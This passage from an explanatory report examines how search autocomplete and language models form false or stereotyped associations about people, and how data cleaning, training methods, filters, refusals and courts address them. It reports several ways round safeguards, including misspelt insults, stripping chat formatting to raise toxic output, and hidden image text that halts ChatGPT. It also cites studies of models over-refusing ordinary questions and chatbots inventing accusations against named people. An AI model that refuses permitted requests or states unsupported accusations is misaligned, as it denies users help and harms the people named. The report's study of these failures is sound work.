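| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

Both word lists removed women more often than men of the same origin. The Hatebase list removed post-colonial people more often, while the Shutterstock list removed them less often. The words on each list partly explain these results. The most common matches on the Shutterstock list included "sex" and "porn", and the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The Hatebase matches included "blacks", "slave" and "married to", so that list could discard a history of slavery or a sentence about whom a woman had married.

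The study covered only text about people with entries in the databases, not text they had written. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier research by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, which found that the word list used to filter C4, a widely used collection of web text, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A filter can therefore protect a group from insults but also delete much of what its members write about themselves. That writing might have given a model less stereotyped associations.

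Filtering for quality does not replace filtering for harm. After the Wikipedia filter, about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful remained. Lists of offensive words also miss false associations, because a polite sentence can be false and most stereotypes can be stated without an offensive word. "Asian parents are strict" would pass every such list, and so would Marrowby's court reports, which are accurate and well written. Adding "fraud" to a list would remove her articles, but it would also remove any article that explained her job.

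### Removing copies and adding swapped ones

Removing duplicates reduces the advantage of a claim that many sites have copied. Suppose 100 pages describe Marrowby correctly and 400 say that she took a bribe, but 350 of those 400 are copies of the other 50. Without the copies, the correct description is twice as common as the rumour. This could matter a lot because, in Krestnikov's maths experiments, models usually preferred a consistent false rule once it was more common than the correct one.

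Removing duplicates only works if the program recognises the copies. If 350 bloggers each retell the rumour in their own words, most of their pages will stay in the data. Removing duplicates can also reduce the amount of accurate information, since newspapers often reprint the same agency report, and 200 copies of a correction would become one. Developers mainly remove duplicates to save computing time and to stop models reproducing passages word for word, so there is little evidence of how it affects false claims about people.

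For stereotypes, developers can rebalance the text by adding copies with the group terms swapped. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 sentences that began "The nurse said that" continued with "she" and 10 with "he". Adding a swapped copy of each makes 200 sentences, 100 with each pronoun. A model that learns these frequencies would then give "she" and "he" equal probability.

The best evidence that such changes work is the OLMo 2 experiment described earlier, in which replacing pronouns weakened stereotypes about professions. But the experiment didn't add copies, and its models were small, so it doesn't establish how well adding copies would work for a leading chatbot.

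Adding a copy of every text with the group terms swapped doubles the amount of text, and some of the copies will be absurd or false. A biography of Marie Curie would gain a version about a man, and exchanging "Muslims" and "Christians" would produce text saying that Christians make a pilgrimage to Mecca. Programs can skip sentences with names or religious practices, but those are often the sentences that describe real people. Swapping can also erase true differences that a medical model should take into account, such as the higher rate of a disease in one group.

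### Debiasing that left the bias in place

Another approach is to change what the system has learned. Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found the direction that separates "he" from "she" and removed it from every word that isn't gendered by definition. This removed the gender component from "nurse" but not from "mother". Another team trained new embeddings so that most of the gender information went into the last number of each list, which a developer could leave out.

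Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether two debiasing methods had removed the bias. They took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with gender in the original embeddings, half male and half female. They trained a classifier on the debiased embeddings of 1,000 of these words to predict each word's original gender association, then tested it on the other 4,000. It was right 89 per cent of the time for Bolukbasi's method and 97 per cent for the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

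The classifier could do this because the words had kept most of their neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that sorted job applications could pick up the same pattern without using a gendered word. Both teams had measured success mainly by the gender direction, which their methods were designed to remove, so their scores made the bias look much smaller than it was.

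Modern language models are very different from these embeddings, so the percentages don't apply to them, but developers can easily make the same mistake. If a developer trains a chatbot to give balanced answers to a set of questions about nurses, the developer can't use those same questions to tell whether the stereotype is gone. The developer also needs to test something the training didn't target, such as the ages and job histories in the CVs the chatbot writes.

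### Lowering the probable falsehoods

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, try to stop common facts from overshadowing rare ones. They argue that it isn't enough to repeat the rare fact, and that training should also lower the probability of the common wrong answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask a pretrained model many questions with known answers, and collect the answers it finds most probable for each type of question.
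2. Remove the correct answer for each question. The remaining popular answers serve as falsehoods to train against.
3. Train the model to raise the probability of the correct answer relative to the false ones, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.
4. At the same time, continue ordinary next-word training on the correct answers, so that the model doesn't just make every answer less likely.

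They tested this on models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with questions that included some from PopQA, a dataset with many little-known facts. The smallest Qwen3 model, with four billion parameters, improved from 13 to 38 per cent correct. Ordinary training on the same facts reached 30 per cent, and using only the comparison between true and false answers reduced accuracy to 10 per cent. The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, improved from 19 to 63 per cent.

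The training questions came from the same datasets as the tests, so these gains mostly show that the method can teach chosen facts. They give little evidence about facts that the training left out. The method had modest side effects. The small model's score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 per cent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6 to 81.0 per cent on school maths problems, but rose from 14.5 to 17.2 per cent on a harder maths test. A more conventional form of further training reduced the school maths score much further, to 0.5 per cent.

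To use this method for Marrowby, a developer would need a record showing that she is a court reporter. The false answers used in training would also have to include "fraudster". For a question about someone's occupation, the model's popular wrong answers would probably be things like "politician" or "actor", and training against those would do nothing about "fraudster". A developer who already knew about a specific accusation could add it to the false answers, but somebody would have to find and check it first. Millions of private people also have no entry in any database of facts.

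### Rewarding "I don't know"

When a model has too little information about someone, the best answer may be "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes scoring tests so that this answer does better on average than a low-confidence guess. Each question includes a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

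With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure that Marrowby was born in Leeds. Under ordinary scoring, guessing scores 0.6 points on average. Under the new rule, it scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9, which is −3 points, so the model scores better by saying that it doesn't know. Guessing improves its expected score only if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

Kalai and his colleagues want developers to put this rule into the main tests they already compete on, because a separate test of honesty is easy to ignore. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give partial credit. They don't show how much a model trained under the new rule would improve.

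The rule works only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On one set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after later training. Frequent repetition of a rumour can also make a model confident in a wrong answer. If a model has 95 per cent confidence in a rumour that Marrowby took a bribe, a threshold of 90 per cent won't stop the model from repeating it.

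Liu and colleagues add that models trained to answer "I don't know" can become "lazy" and give that answer too often. This seems to do little harm when the question is about a private person's criminal record. It does more harm if the model also leaves out that Marrowby is a reporter, because that fact could have corrected a user who had heard the rumour.

### Editing one person's facts

Someone who finds a false accusation about herself may want the company to remove it from the model. Knowledge editing is meant to do this by finding and changing the numbers inside the model most closely connected with one fact. Unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain information, often by training it to stop giving the answer. Both take much less computation than repeating pretraining without the offending pages.

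Changing one fact about a person without affecting others is hard. Removing the link between Marrowby and fraud altogether, for example, would stop the model from calling her a fraudster, but might also stop it from naming the trials she covered. The Copperton experiment suggests that training on "Ines Marrowby did not commit fraud" could even strengthen the link. Teaching the model that she reported on the fraud would probably be safer.

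A useful test of such an edit would check at least four things:

- whether the accusation comes back under different wording, in another language, or in reverse ("Which reporter went to prison for fraud?");
- whether the model still gets other facts about Marrowby right;
- whether it still knows who the real defendants were;
- whether the accusation returns after further training, or when a search engine supplies her articles.

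There are reasons to expect failures on each. The OLMo 2 experiments suggest that removing the pages that state an accusation may not be enough. As for other knowledge, Liu and colleagues cite research showing that many edits can degrade a model's general abilities, so a company might manage one correction for Marrowby but struggle with a million corrections. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a 2024 study in which training on new information first reduced made-up answers and later increased them.

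Copilot's false accusations against Martin Bernklau returned after they had stopped, which shows why a single check isn't enough. Public accounts don't establish whether Microsoft had changed the model, changed the pages it received or only blocked the answer. If the error came from the retrieved pages, editing the model might not have fixed it.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Repetition strengthens a rumour, so the most useful changes make repetition count for less. Discounting bursts and removing duplicates do this without anyone having to know that the rumour is false. Counting distinct users helps if only a few people are repeating the rumour. Once someone has checked the claim and found it false, developers can also train against it, as in PretrainRL. Correcting clicks for position stops a rumour from staying at the top just because it started there, but won't move it down if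 people prefer to read about it.

Stereotypes don't usually have a correct answer to train towards, so PretrainRL and fact editing don't suit them well. Rebalancing and swapping are better suited because they change a pattern across many sentences, but the developer has to choose the new pattern. If women hold 85 per cent of nursing jobs in a country, a model that writes about equal numbers of male and female nurses is less stereotyped but also less accurate about that country. The developer could reasonably choose equal numbers for a model that writes stories, and the real proportion for one that estimates how many nurses are women.

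Confusions of roles are the hardest to fix by cleaning data, since every page about Marrowby may already be correct, with nothing false to filter out. Removing duplicates would still leave her name beside "fraud". Adding text that makes the relation harder to miss may help, as the indirect wording did in the Copperton experiment. Researchers could test this on bylines by rewriting court reports so that each describes what the reporter did.

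If two people share a name, the training text has to include details that tell them apart, such as their ages, employers and home towns. For a private person, that could mean adding more of her personal information to the training data to stop a model from attributing someone else's criminal conviction to her.

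## What can be changed in what users are shown?

A company can also control what users see without changing the data or the model. The usual method is suppression, which means withholding a suggestion or answer. Suppression can take effect quickly, which matters to someone like Ines Marrowby if people are already seeing "bribe" beside her name.

### How a search engine filters its suggestions

Companies say little about their filters because the details would help people evade them. Hazen and colleagues describe the usual parts. A possible suggestion passes through them in roughly this order:

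1. A classifier scores the whole phrase, and the system drops phrases that score badly. Engineers train the classifier on searches that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. A blocklist removes phrases that contain certain highly offensive words, along with complete phrases that moderators have already banned.
3. Rules for names look for a person's name combined with an insult, in patterns such as "why is [person] so [insult]".
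4. Human reviewers look for what the software missed. Some companies use "red teams", who try to provoke bad suggestions before the public sees them.
5. Users report what still gets through, and moderators can add it to the blocklist.

Blocklists and classifiers make different mistakes. A blocklist that includes "scum" stops insults, but also stops "what is pond scum". A classifier can recognise insults that nobody has listed, but tends to flag more harmless searches than hand-written rules do. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" looks like abuse, but "Stupid Girl" is one of her songs. People also misspell insults to get past the filters, and Hazen and colleagues found "is an eediot" after people's names in Bing's search logs.

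A filter can be accurate and still remove more harmless suggestions than unacceptable ones. Suppose a search engine generates a million possible suggestions, of which 10,000 are unacceptable. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would remove 9,500 unacceptable suggestions and 19,800 harmless ones. Engineers could make the classifier less strict, but then more unacceptable suggestions would get through.

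When a filter removes a suggestion, the next one on the list takes its place and may be just as bad. If there are ten bad candidates and the filter has a 90 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65 per cent. Some engines therefore use an "N-strike rule", which shows the user no suggestions at all if the filter catches N or more bad candidates near the top of the list. If N is three, three insults about Ines Marrowby would also remove harmless suggestions such as "ines marrowby age".

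User reports don't always lead to action. When Kayser-Bril showed Microsoft the results of the AlgorithmWatch audit, the company said it had acted on suggestions that broke its policies. In Media Diversity Institute's *Google in Russian*, researchers describe typing "baba", a Russian word for an old woman that can be an insult when used for all women, around the start of 2019. They got suggestions meaning "women are animals" and "women are evil". They reported both to Google, but the suggestions were still there when *Google in Russian* was published.

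### Google's rules about people

Google has two main rules that protect people from damaging predictions. One bars predictions that associate "potentially disparaging or sensitive terms" with named individuals. It covers predictions that may involve harassment, threats or inappropriate sexualisation, or that expose private information in a way that could lead to harassment or identity theft. The other bars predictions that readers could interpret as accusing an individual or group of a "serious malevolent act" without well-established or expert evidence.

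Only the rule on serious acts depends on evidence, so it might allow Google to suggest "fraud" after a convicted swindler's name. The rule on disparaging terms could still forbid it. That rule is more useful for Marrowby because nobody has to establish whether she committed fraud. But the software has to recognise "Ines Marrowby" as a person's name and "fraud" as disparaging, even though fraud is also the subject she writes about.

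Google also tries to automatically catch predictions that are unlikely to lead to much reliable content, such as unconfirmed rumours after a news event. This would have suited the Bettina Wulff case, because people were searching for a rumour that newspapers were not reporting. It may work less well once a newspaper publishes a denial, because reliable pages about Marrowby's supposed bribe would then exist just as thousands of people began searching for it.

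Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific material, and for predictions that help people understand current events. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "was woodrow wilson a racist", which is more likely to be a question about history than an attempt to defame a president who died a century ago. They recommend checking a trusted database before allowing such a suggestion. The exception for current events is harder to apply because a false accusation against a politician is also news.

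When a bad prediction gets past the software, Google's enforcement teams remove it and closely related variations. Anyone can still type the full search and get results.

In a June 2016 post, Google said it had changed autocomplete "a while ago" to avoid completing people's names with offensive or disparaging terms, and that the filter applied to everyone equally. It widened its other rules in 2018, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete*. Google extended its ban on hateful predictions, which had covered characteristics such as race and religion, to predictions that people perceive as hateful or prejudiced towards any individual or group. It also barred predictions that glorify violence or disparage its victims.

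The 2018 changes made exceptions for compelling public interest and for titles of works. For example, a sensitive song title could appear if the suggestion also included a word such as "lyrics". Google's current page adds rules on elections and health that were not in Search Engine Land's list. Google now bars predictions that take a position for or against a political figure or make claims about the integrity of an election.

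### Which groups get the most protection?

Google has written rules that cover many groups, but it doesn't protect them all equally. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023) compared Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. The engines filtered suggestions most heavily for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnic groups or peoples. They filtered less for age and gender, where negative stereotypes still appeared.

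Google and DuckDuckGo both filtered completions heavily, but in different ways. Slides by Leidinger describe one engine that withheld all completions for the most sensitive groups, and later work by the same researchers identifies it as DuckDuckGo. Google sometimes showed positive completions instead. Yahoo was the most permissive, and its completions for "Why are Jews so" included "cheap" and "rich".

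How much Google filters its search suggestions also depends on the language. For *Algorithmic probing* (2023), Rogers repeated searches that journalists and researchers had found to produce offensive results on Google. Google now heavily filtered suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality, although with gaps, but did not filter stereotypes about age and gendered professions. It also filtered more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. *Algorithmic power and African indigenous languages* reports an apparent lack of filtering in Amharic, Kiswahili and Somali.

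The gap between languages also appears in Facebook's search warnings. In *Facebook's Search Interventions*, 49.1 per cent of the English words tested triggered a warning, compared with 21.1 per cent of the Spanish words. A company that fixes a suggestion about Marrowby in English could easily leave its translation in place.

Google's suggestions have continued to change. In a chapter of Rogers's *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (2025), Sal Hagen and Guillén Torres report that Google suggested "beautiful" after "why are Black women" in early 2025. Users can't tell from the suggestion whether Google had removed the insults and left a popular search, or had deliberately favoured a positive one.

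### The cost of an empty list

A search engine can prevent bad suggestions about a group by showing none. In 2020, Hazen and colleagues found that neither Google nor Bing gave any suggestions after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". Earlier versions had produced very offensive ones. But showing no suggestions also removes ordinary questions about what members of a religion believe or when they fast.

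Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) measured this drawback for people's names. In December 2021, the Canadian research group tested Bing with nearly 98,000 names from English Wikipedia and about 7,000 written in Chinese characters. It entered each name without its last letter, in full, and in full followed by a space. Citizen Lab concluded that Bing was censoring a name if Bing never suggested it, even though Bing's own data showed at least 35 searches for it in six months.

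In the US English version, 641 names in English letters met this definition. Citizen Lab linked 436 of them with eroticism, a category that included victims of leaked nude photographs. Bing also withheld the name of Ilona Staller, a former pornographic actress who went into Italian politics. A filter against sexual content can therefore make it harder to learn about someone's political career.

Other people seem to have been on the list by accident. Bing gave no suggestions for Dick Cheney or the actor Dick Van Dyke, most likely because of their first name. In other cases, the suggestions were about a more famous person with a similar name, without any censorship. For example, the suggestions for "Gordon Ramsey", an actor, were about the chef Gordon Ramsay.

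Some of the suppression was political. Of the 32 names in Chinese characters that Bing withheld from its suggestions in the US, 30 were politically sensitive in China, compared with 11 of 120 names chosen at random from those it did suggest. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The withheld names in English letters included Xi Jinping and Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned colleagues about early COVID-19 infections. No US law required Bing to withhold any of these names. The same names were missing in DuckDuckGo and the Windows search box, which both used Bing's suggestions. A filter on names can therefore affect other products, whose users have no way of knowing why a name is missing.

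A warning is less drastic than an empty list. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes banners that Google places above results that are low in quality, a poor match for the search or changing rapidly. A search engine could use such a banner to warn someone looking up Marrowby's supposed bribe that the reports are new and incomplete, while still letting them read her denial.

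### Refusals by language models

Language models can refuse a request instead of completing it. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, tested refusals in seven open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models openings such as "Why are" and "How should", followed by one of 171 groups, and let them write up to 20 tokens. They used software to measure four things:

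- how often the model refused;
- how many answers were toxic, meaning hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful;
- how positive the language was;
- how much regard the answer expressed for the group.

They then repeated the test with a safety prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. The table gives refusals and toxic answers out of 4,176 answers per model.

| Model | Refusals without / with safety prompt | Toxic answers without / with safety prompt |
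|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 71.6% / 98.7% | 1 / 2 |
| Mistral | 62.0% / 45.2% | 6 / 3 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4% / 26.6% | 1 / 8 |
| Zephyr | 18.3% / 15.6% | 6 / 7 |
| Sailor | 8.4% / 9.5% | 12 / 60 |
| Starling | 7.0% / 24.3% | 0 / 1 |
| Falcon | 0% / 0% | 162 / 222 |

The safety prompt reduced toxic answers only for Mistral. Sailor and Falcon gave many more toxic answers with the prompt than without it. Starling gave almost no toxic answers even though it rarely refused, so a model can avoid abusing groups without refusing most questions about them.

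The safety prompt improved the scores for language and regard in most models. Llama 2's score for regard, for example, rose from 29 to 81. But these scores exclude refusals, so the higher figure is based on about 1 per cent of Llama 2's answers. The refusal rates are also uncertain. The table counts answers that open with phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, while a classifier put Llama 2's refusal rate with the safety prompt at 51 per cent.

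Some refusals came too late, as when Falcon completed "Why do Black women" with "are so angry?" and then apologised that it couldn't respond. Single words also seemed to trigger refusals. For example, several models consistently refused questions containing "gay" but rarely refused those about bisexual or asexual people. This resembles Bing's treatment of people called Dick, although the models' behaviour came from training and not necessarily from a list of words.

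These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are much less capable than current chatbots, so the percentages are out of date. Newer tests, such as the 2026 study of occupational stereotypes by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, examine somewhat different behaviour. The rate of toxic answers doesn't measure stereotypes about jobs, because a story about a female nurse isn't toxic.

Search companies can also withhold an AI answer without asking the model to refuse. In November 2024, Hagen and Torres entered 2,914 questions from online forums into Google and Bing. Both engines added fewer extra features, such as AI answers and video boxes, to the results for controversial questions. Google averaged 2.1 features for controversial questions and 3 for the others. For some searches that mentioned "trump" or "harris", the engines left out AI answers. This prevents false AI claims about those politicians,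 but a company is much less likely to have a special rule for a regional court reporter.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. Other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped to expose the bribery. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, an American law professor.

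OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it soon removed the block. It probably blocked Hood's and Turley's names because of the earlier false accusations, but it didn't explain each block.

A block on a name matches only the letters, so it applies to everyone who has that name. The block on "Jonathan Turley" also affected other people called Jonathan Turley, and a teacher with a student of that name couldn't get ChatGPT to write out the class list. People could also misuse the blocks. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that a blocked name written in faint text in an image could make ChatGPT stop partway through a reply.

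The block probably stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against Hood under his full name. But it also stopped ChatGPT from explaining that he was the whistleblower, which might have helped someone who had already read the false version.

### Why a suppressed association can return

A filter hides an association without removing it from the query log or the model. If Google blocks the suggestion "ines marrowby bribe", people can still search for the phrase, and some may type "ines marrowby backhander" instead. If enough people do, the new phrase can become a suggestion too, unless the filter also covers variations. Blocking the first phrase weakens the feedback loop because nobody can select it from the list, but it doesn't affect searches prompted by news or gossip.

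Changing the format of a prompt can be enough to change how a language model answers. Chatbots normally receive a user's text inside special formatting that marks it as part of a conversation. When Leidinger and Rogers left this formatting out and used no safety prompt, toxic answers rose from 1 to 136 for Llama 2 and from 0 to 155 for Starling. Refusals also became much rarer. Falcon's toxic answers fell from 162 to 90, but its developers hadn't trained it with this formatting. For the other models, much of their good behaviour evidently depended on treating the text as a conversation.

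Most users of a commercial chatbot can't remove its formatting, but a developer who builds an autocomplete tool from an open model might remove it without realising the effect. A refusal can also fail when a user changes language or asks for a story instead of a fact, or when the company updates the model. The false claims about Martin Bernklau disappeared from Copilot but came back within days.

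A permanent blocklist guards against some of these failures because, as Hazen and colleagues note, it keeps a banned phrase hidden even if an updated classifier would let it through. But someone has to add each new wording to the list, and only changing the model can weaken the association behind all of them. Leidinger and Rogers warn that developers might use their test questions to fix the visible answers while leaving the underlying problem in place.

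### Checking the sources and the person

Instead of blocking a name, a company can check each claim in an answer before displaying it. For an answer based on web pages, this can work as follows:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, such as "Marrowby is a reporter" and "Marrowby went to prison in 2019".
2. Find the passage that is supposed to support each claim.
3. Have a model or a person judge whether the passage supports it.
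4. Remove or rewrite any claim without support.

Checking whether cited pages support an answer could catch the kind of error James Keene alleges, in which Google's AI Overviews made false statements and cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of them. Unsupported claims were common in early AI search products. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four of them, including Bing Chat, and found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences. Current products may do much better or worse, but a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that anyone has checked it.

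A system that checks claims against web pages also needs to check whether the pages are about the same person. Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with a convicted terrorist. Checking each claim wouldn't have been enough to prevent this, because one page could support the sentence about his career and another the sentence about the prison term. The system could compare ages, home towns, employers and dates, and keep the pages apart if these conflict. If there are too few details to decide, it could present two people separately or ask the user which one they mean.

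Models can use such details well when those details are available, as in the test with pairs of similar scientists. But private people often have little information online, so the check may fail for those who most need it.

A confusion of roles is even harder to catch. If the checking model makes the same mistake about Marrowby's byline as the model that wrote the answer, it will approve the answer. A stricter rule could allow an accusation of a crime only when a passage explicitly names the person as the offender. Marrowby's articles would not support the accusation under this rule, because they name the defendant, not Marrowby.

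### Changing the order

Re-ranking changes which results users see first without removing any. The system can set a minimum share for each group and then choose the most relevant results that meet it. Suppose an image search for "reporter" finds pictures of four men, with relevance scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90, and two women, with scores of 0.88 and 0.80. Ranking by score alone puts the four men first. If women must make up at least half of the top two results and half of the top four, the order becomes man, woman, man, woman, with scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.80.

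LinkedIn uses a method like this in the tool recruiters use to search for candidates. The method aims to make the gender balance near the top of the results reflect that of all the candidates who match the search. LinkedIn engineers led by Sahin Cem Geyik reported in 2019 that, in a trial on live searches, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without a significant change in the company's business measures. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users of the tool.

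The trial measured what recruiters saw, not whom they hired or what they believed. The method also requires a target gender balance and data on each person's gender. LinkedIn can base its target on the pool of matching candidates, but an image search for "reporter" has no obvious equivalent.

For an individual, a search engine could reserve one of the top three places for a page that states what the person does for a living. Marrowby's staff profile would then stay visible during a widely followed trial. A recommender could stop promoting posts that name a suspect until the police confirm the name. X and TikTok failed to do this with the false name that spread after the Southport attack. People could still find the posts by looking for them, but the platform would not recommend them to others. This rule would also delay the spread of true names, and it would work badly in countries where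 the police themselves spread false accusations.

### Who should decide?

All of these controls require someone to choose what counts as disparaging, how much evidence an accusation needs and when the public interest justifies an exception. In a study published in 2026, Jhaver interviewed 20 regular search users about these choices for autocomplete. The users broadly agreed that companies should remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content. Many also wanted companies to deal with false news and stereotypes, but found it hard to say where the limits should be.

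The participants mostly held the companies responsible, and expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. They also saw a role for lawmakers, website owners and users. They all agreed that the buttons for reporting a suggestion are too hard to find. They wanted to hear what happened to their reports and why, and to see the sources behind each suggestion.

Twenty interviews can show what concerns people have, but not how common those concerns are. Some of the requests also conflict. Explaining why a suggestion appeared or disappeared would help honest users challenge mistakes, but a detailed explanation would help others get round the filter. A company could partly avoid this problem by telling the person who reported a suggestion which rule it applied, without revealing the exact words or thresholds in its software.

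Participants also often asked for personal controls, such as word filters and ways to block or mute suggestions. These would let people with different tastes use the same search engine, and would spare the company some decisions about what is offensive. They would be much less useful to the person a suggestion is about. Marrowby could hide "bribe" from her own screen, but her neighbours and future employers would still see it.

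## Is a company responsible for an association its users created?

Google answered Bettina Wulff's lawsuit by pointing to what its users had typed. On this view, a search engine only reflects its users' searches, so anyone who objects to an association should blame the users.

The company's strongest defence is that the suggestion "Ines marrowby bribe" shows that people search for those words, which is true. It isn't a sentence and doesn't claim that Ines Marrowby took a bribe, and someone who selects it may well find her denial. If a search engine had to remove every suggestion that might damage a reputation, it would also hide real scandals, and politicians with good lawyers would benefit most. The company is also badly placed to judge whether an association is true, because it would have to investigate millions of people it knows nothing about.

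Much of this is right, but the query log alone doesn't determine the list. With the same 10,000 searches in the earlier example, "bribe" came first when the engine counted every search and third when it discounted sudden bursts. The company also decides whether to use searches or the text of links, how many suggestions to show and which to withhold. Google has had a rule against disparaging predictions about named people since at least 2016, so it already accepts that some popular searches should not become suggestions.

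Running a filter doesn't by itself mean a company should be liable for everything the filter misses. A New York court came close to that view in 1995, when it treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts partly because Prodigy moderated them. A rival that didn't moderate had escaped liability four years earlier. Removing nothing was therefore the safest policy, and the US Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 largely to undo that incentive. It is fairer to judge a company by what it does after it learns of a specific false association than by whether it filters.

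### Noble's argument and the free-speech reply

Safiya Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a different argument against the mirror defence in her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). When she searched Google for "black girls" in 2011, the first result was a pornographic site. Black girls were a minority of users and had little money to spend on advertising or on raising a site's ranking, so they had little influence over the results for their own group. Noble argues that such results shape values as well as reflect them, because people trust search engines to show what is important about a subject. Google later changed the results for that search, which supports her claim that the company had a choice.

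Her evidence is mainly her own searches and her interpretation of them, so it can't show how far the results changed anyone's values. The experiments with pictures of wig-makers and politicians give her some support, because unrepresentative results shifted people's estimates of facts such as how many women sit in parliament, though such estimates are not values.

The usual argument against holding a search company responsible appeals to freedom of expression. In a 2012 paper that Google commissioned, the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk compared a search engine to a newspaper editor, who also selects and orders other people's material. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects an editor's choices even when they are unfair. A federal judge in New York accepted much of this reasoning in 2014, when he dismissed a suit against Baidu by pro-democracy activists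 whose writings it had left out of its US results. The worry behind the argument is serious, because a government that could order search engines to show fairer results about Black girls could also order them to show more favorable results about the government.

But a company that calls itself an editor can't easily also claim that its results only reflect what users do. It can consistently say that it chooses the order while others supply the content, but then it gives up the claim that users alone decide. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated feeds that platforms curate under their own content rules as protected expression, but left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do. A system that only followed clicks might therefore have a weaker claim to protection. The First Amendment also permits some defamation claims, so the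 free-speech argument works better against Noble's general criticism than against a claim by a named person who has been falsely accused.

### The German autocomplete ruling of 2013

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on the mirror defence on 14 May 2013. The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online and the company's chairman. In May 2010, Google's autocomplete had suggested "Betrug" (fraud) and "Scientology" after the chairman's name. He said he had no connection with Scientology, nobody was investigating him for fraud, and no search result linked him to either.

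Two courts in Cologne had sided with Google. The higher one reasoned that the predictions showed only that other users had typed the words together, or that the words appeared together on other people's pages. The Federal Court disagreed. It held that readers would understand a factual connection between the man and the words, and that the predictions were Google's own content because its software had formed the combinations by processing users' searches. Because the connection was untrue, the chairman's right to his reputation outweighed Google's freedom of expression.

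Google became responsible only when it learned that a prediction violated someone's rights, and from then on it also had to prevent the violation from happening again. It didn't have to check predictions in advance. Under this rule, Google would owe Marrowby nothing for the weeks in which "bribe" appeared before she complained. If she reported it with evidence that it was false, Google would have to remove the suggestion and keep it from coming back.

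The Federal Court sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne, which ruled in April 2014. The claimants won on "Scientology", which Google had at first refused to remove, but lost on "fraud", which it had removed at once. They received no money. Some German lawyers thought this was a sensible balance. Others found it contradictory to call the predictions Google's own content but hold Google responsible only for contributing to someone else's wrong.

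Courts elsewhere reached different conclusions. In 2010 a Paris court ordered Google to stop suggesting "rapist" and "satanist", among other words, after the name of a man who was appealing a conviction for corrupting a minor. But in June 2013, a month after the German ruling, France's Court of Cassation ruled for Google in a case about an insurance company and the suggestion "escroc" (crook). It held that the suggestion came from an automatic process with unpredictable results, and so didn't show that Google intended to say anything. The Italian plaintiff whose name prompted the suggestion "con man" won a removal order from a Milan court in 2011. In 2013 the Tokyo District Court ordered Google to change predictions that linked a man to crimes he hadn't committed, and awarded him 300,000 yen, then about $3,100. A higher court reversed that decision in 2014.

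### When a system writes the sentence

A chatbot or an AI summary states a connection that a search suggestion only implies, and this removes the most persuasive part of the mirror defence. Since 2025 several courts have considered what replaces it, mostly at an early stage:

| Case | Decision | Kind of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | 19 May 2025 | Final judgment without a trial | OpenAI won |
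| Surgeons against Google, Frankfurt | 10 September 2025 | Request for an urgent order | Refused |
| Two publishers against Google, Munich | 28 May 2026 | Interim injunction | Mostly granted |
| Perfume seller against Google, Berlin | 1 June 2026 | Request for an urgent order | Refused |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | 24 July 2026 | Request to dismiss the case | Case continues |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | September 2026 | Request to dismiss the case | Part continues |
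| Doctor against Google, Aachen | 24 September 2026 | Interim injunction | Granted |

An interim injunction forbids something until a court has fully examined the dispute, and the judge may decide whether to grant one based on sworn statements, without hearing witnesses. An American judge who refuses to dismiss a case has decided only that the plaintiff would have a valid claim if the alleged facts were true.

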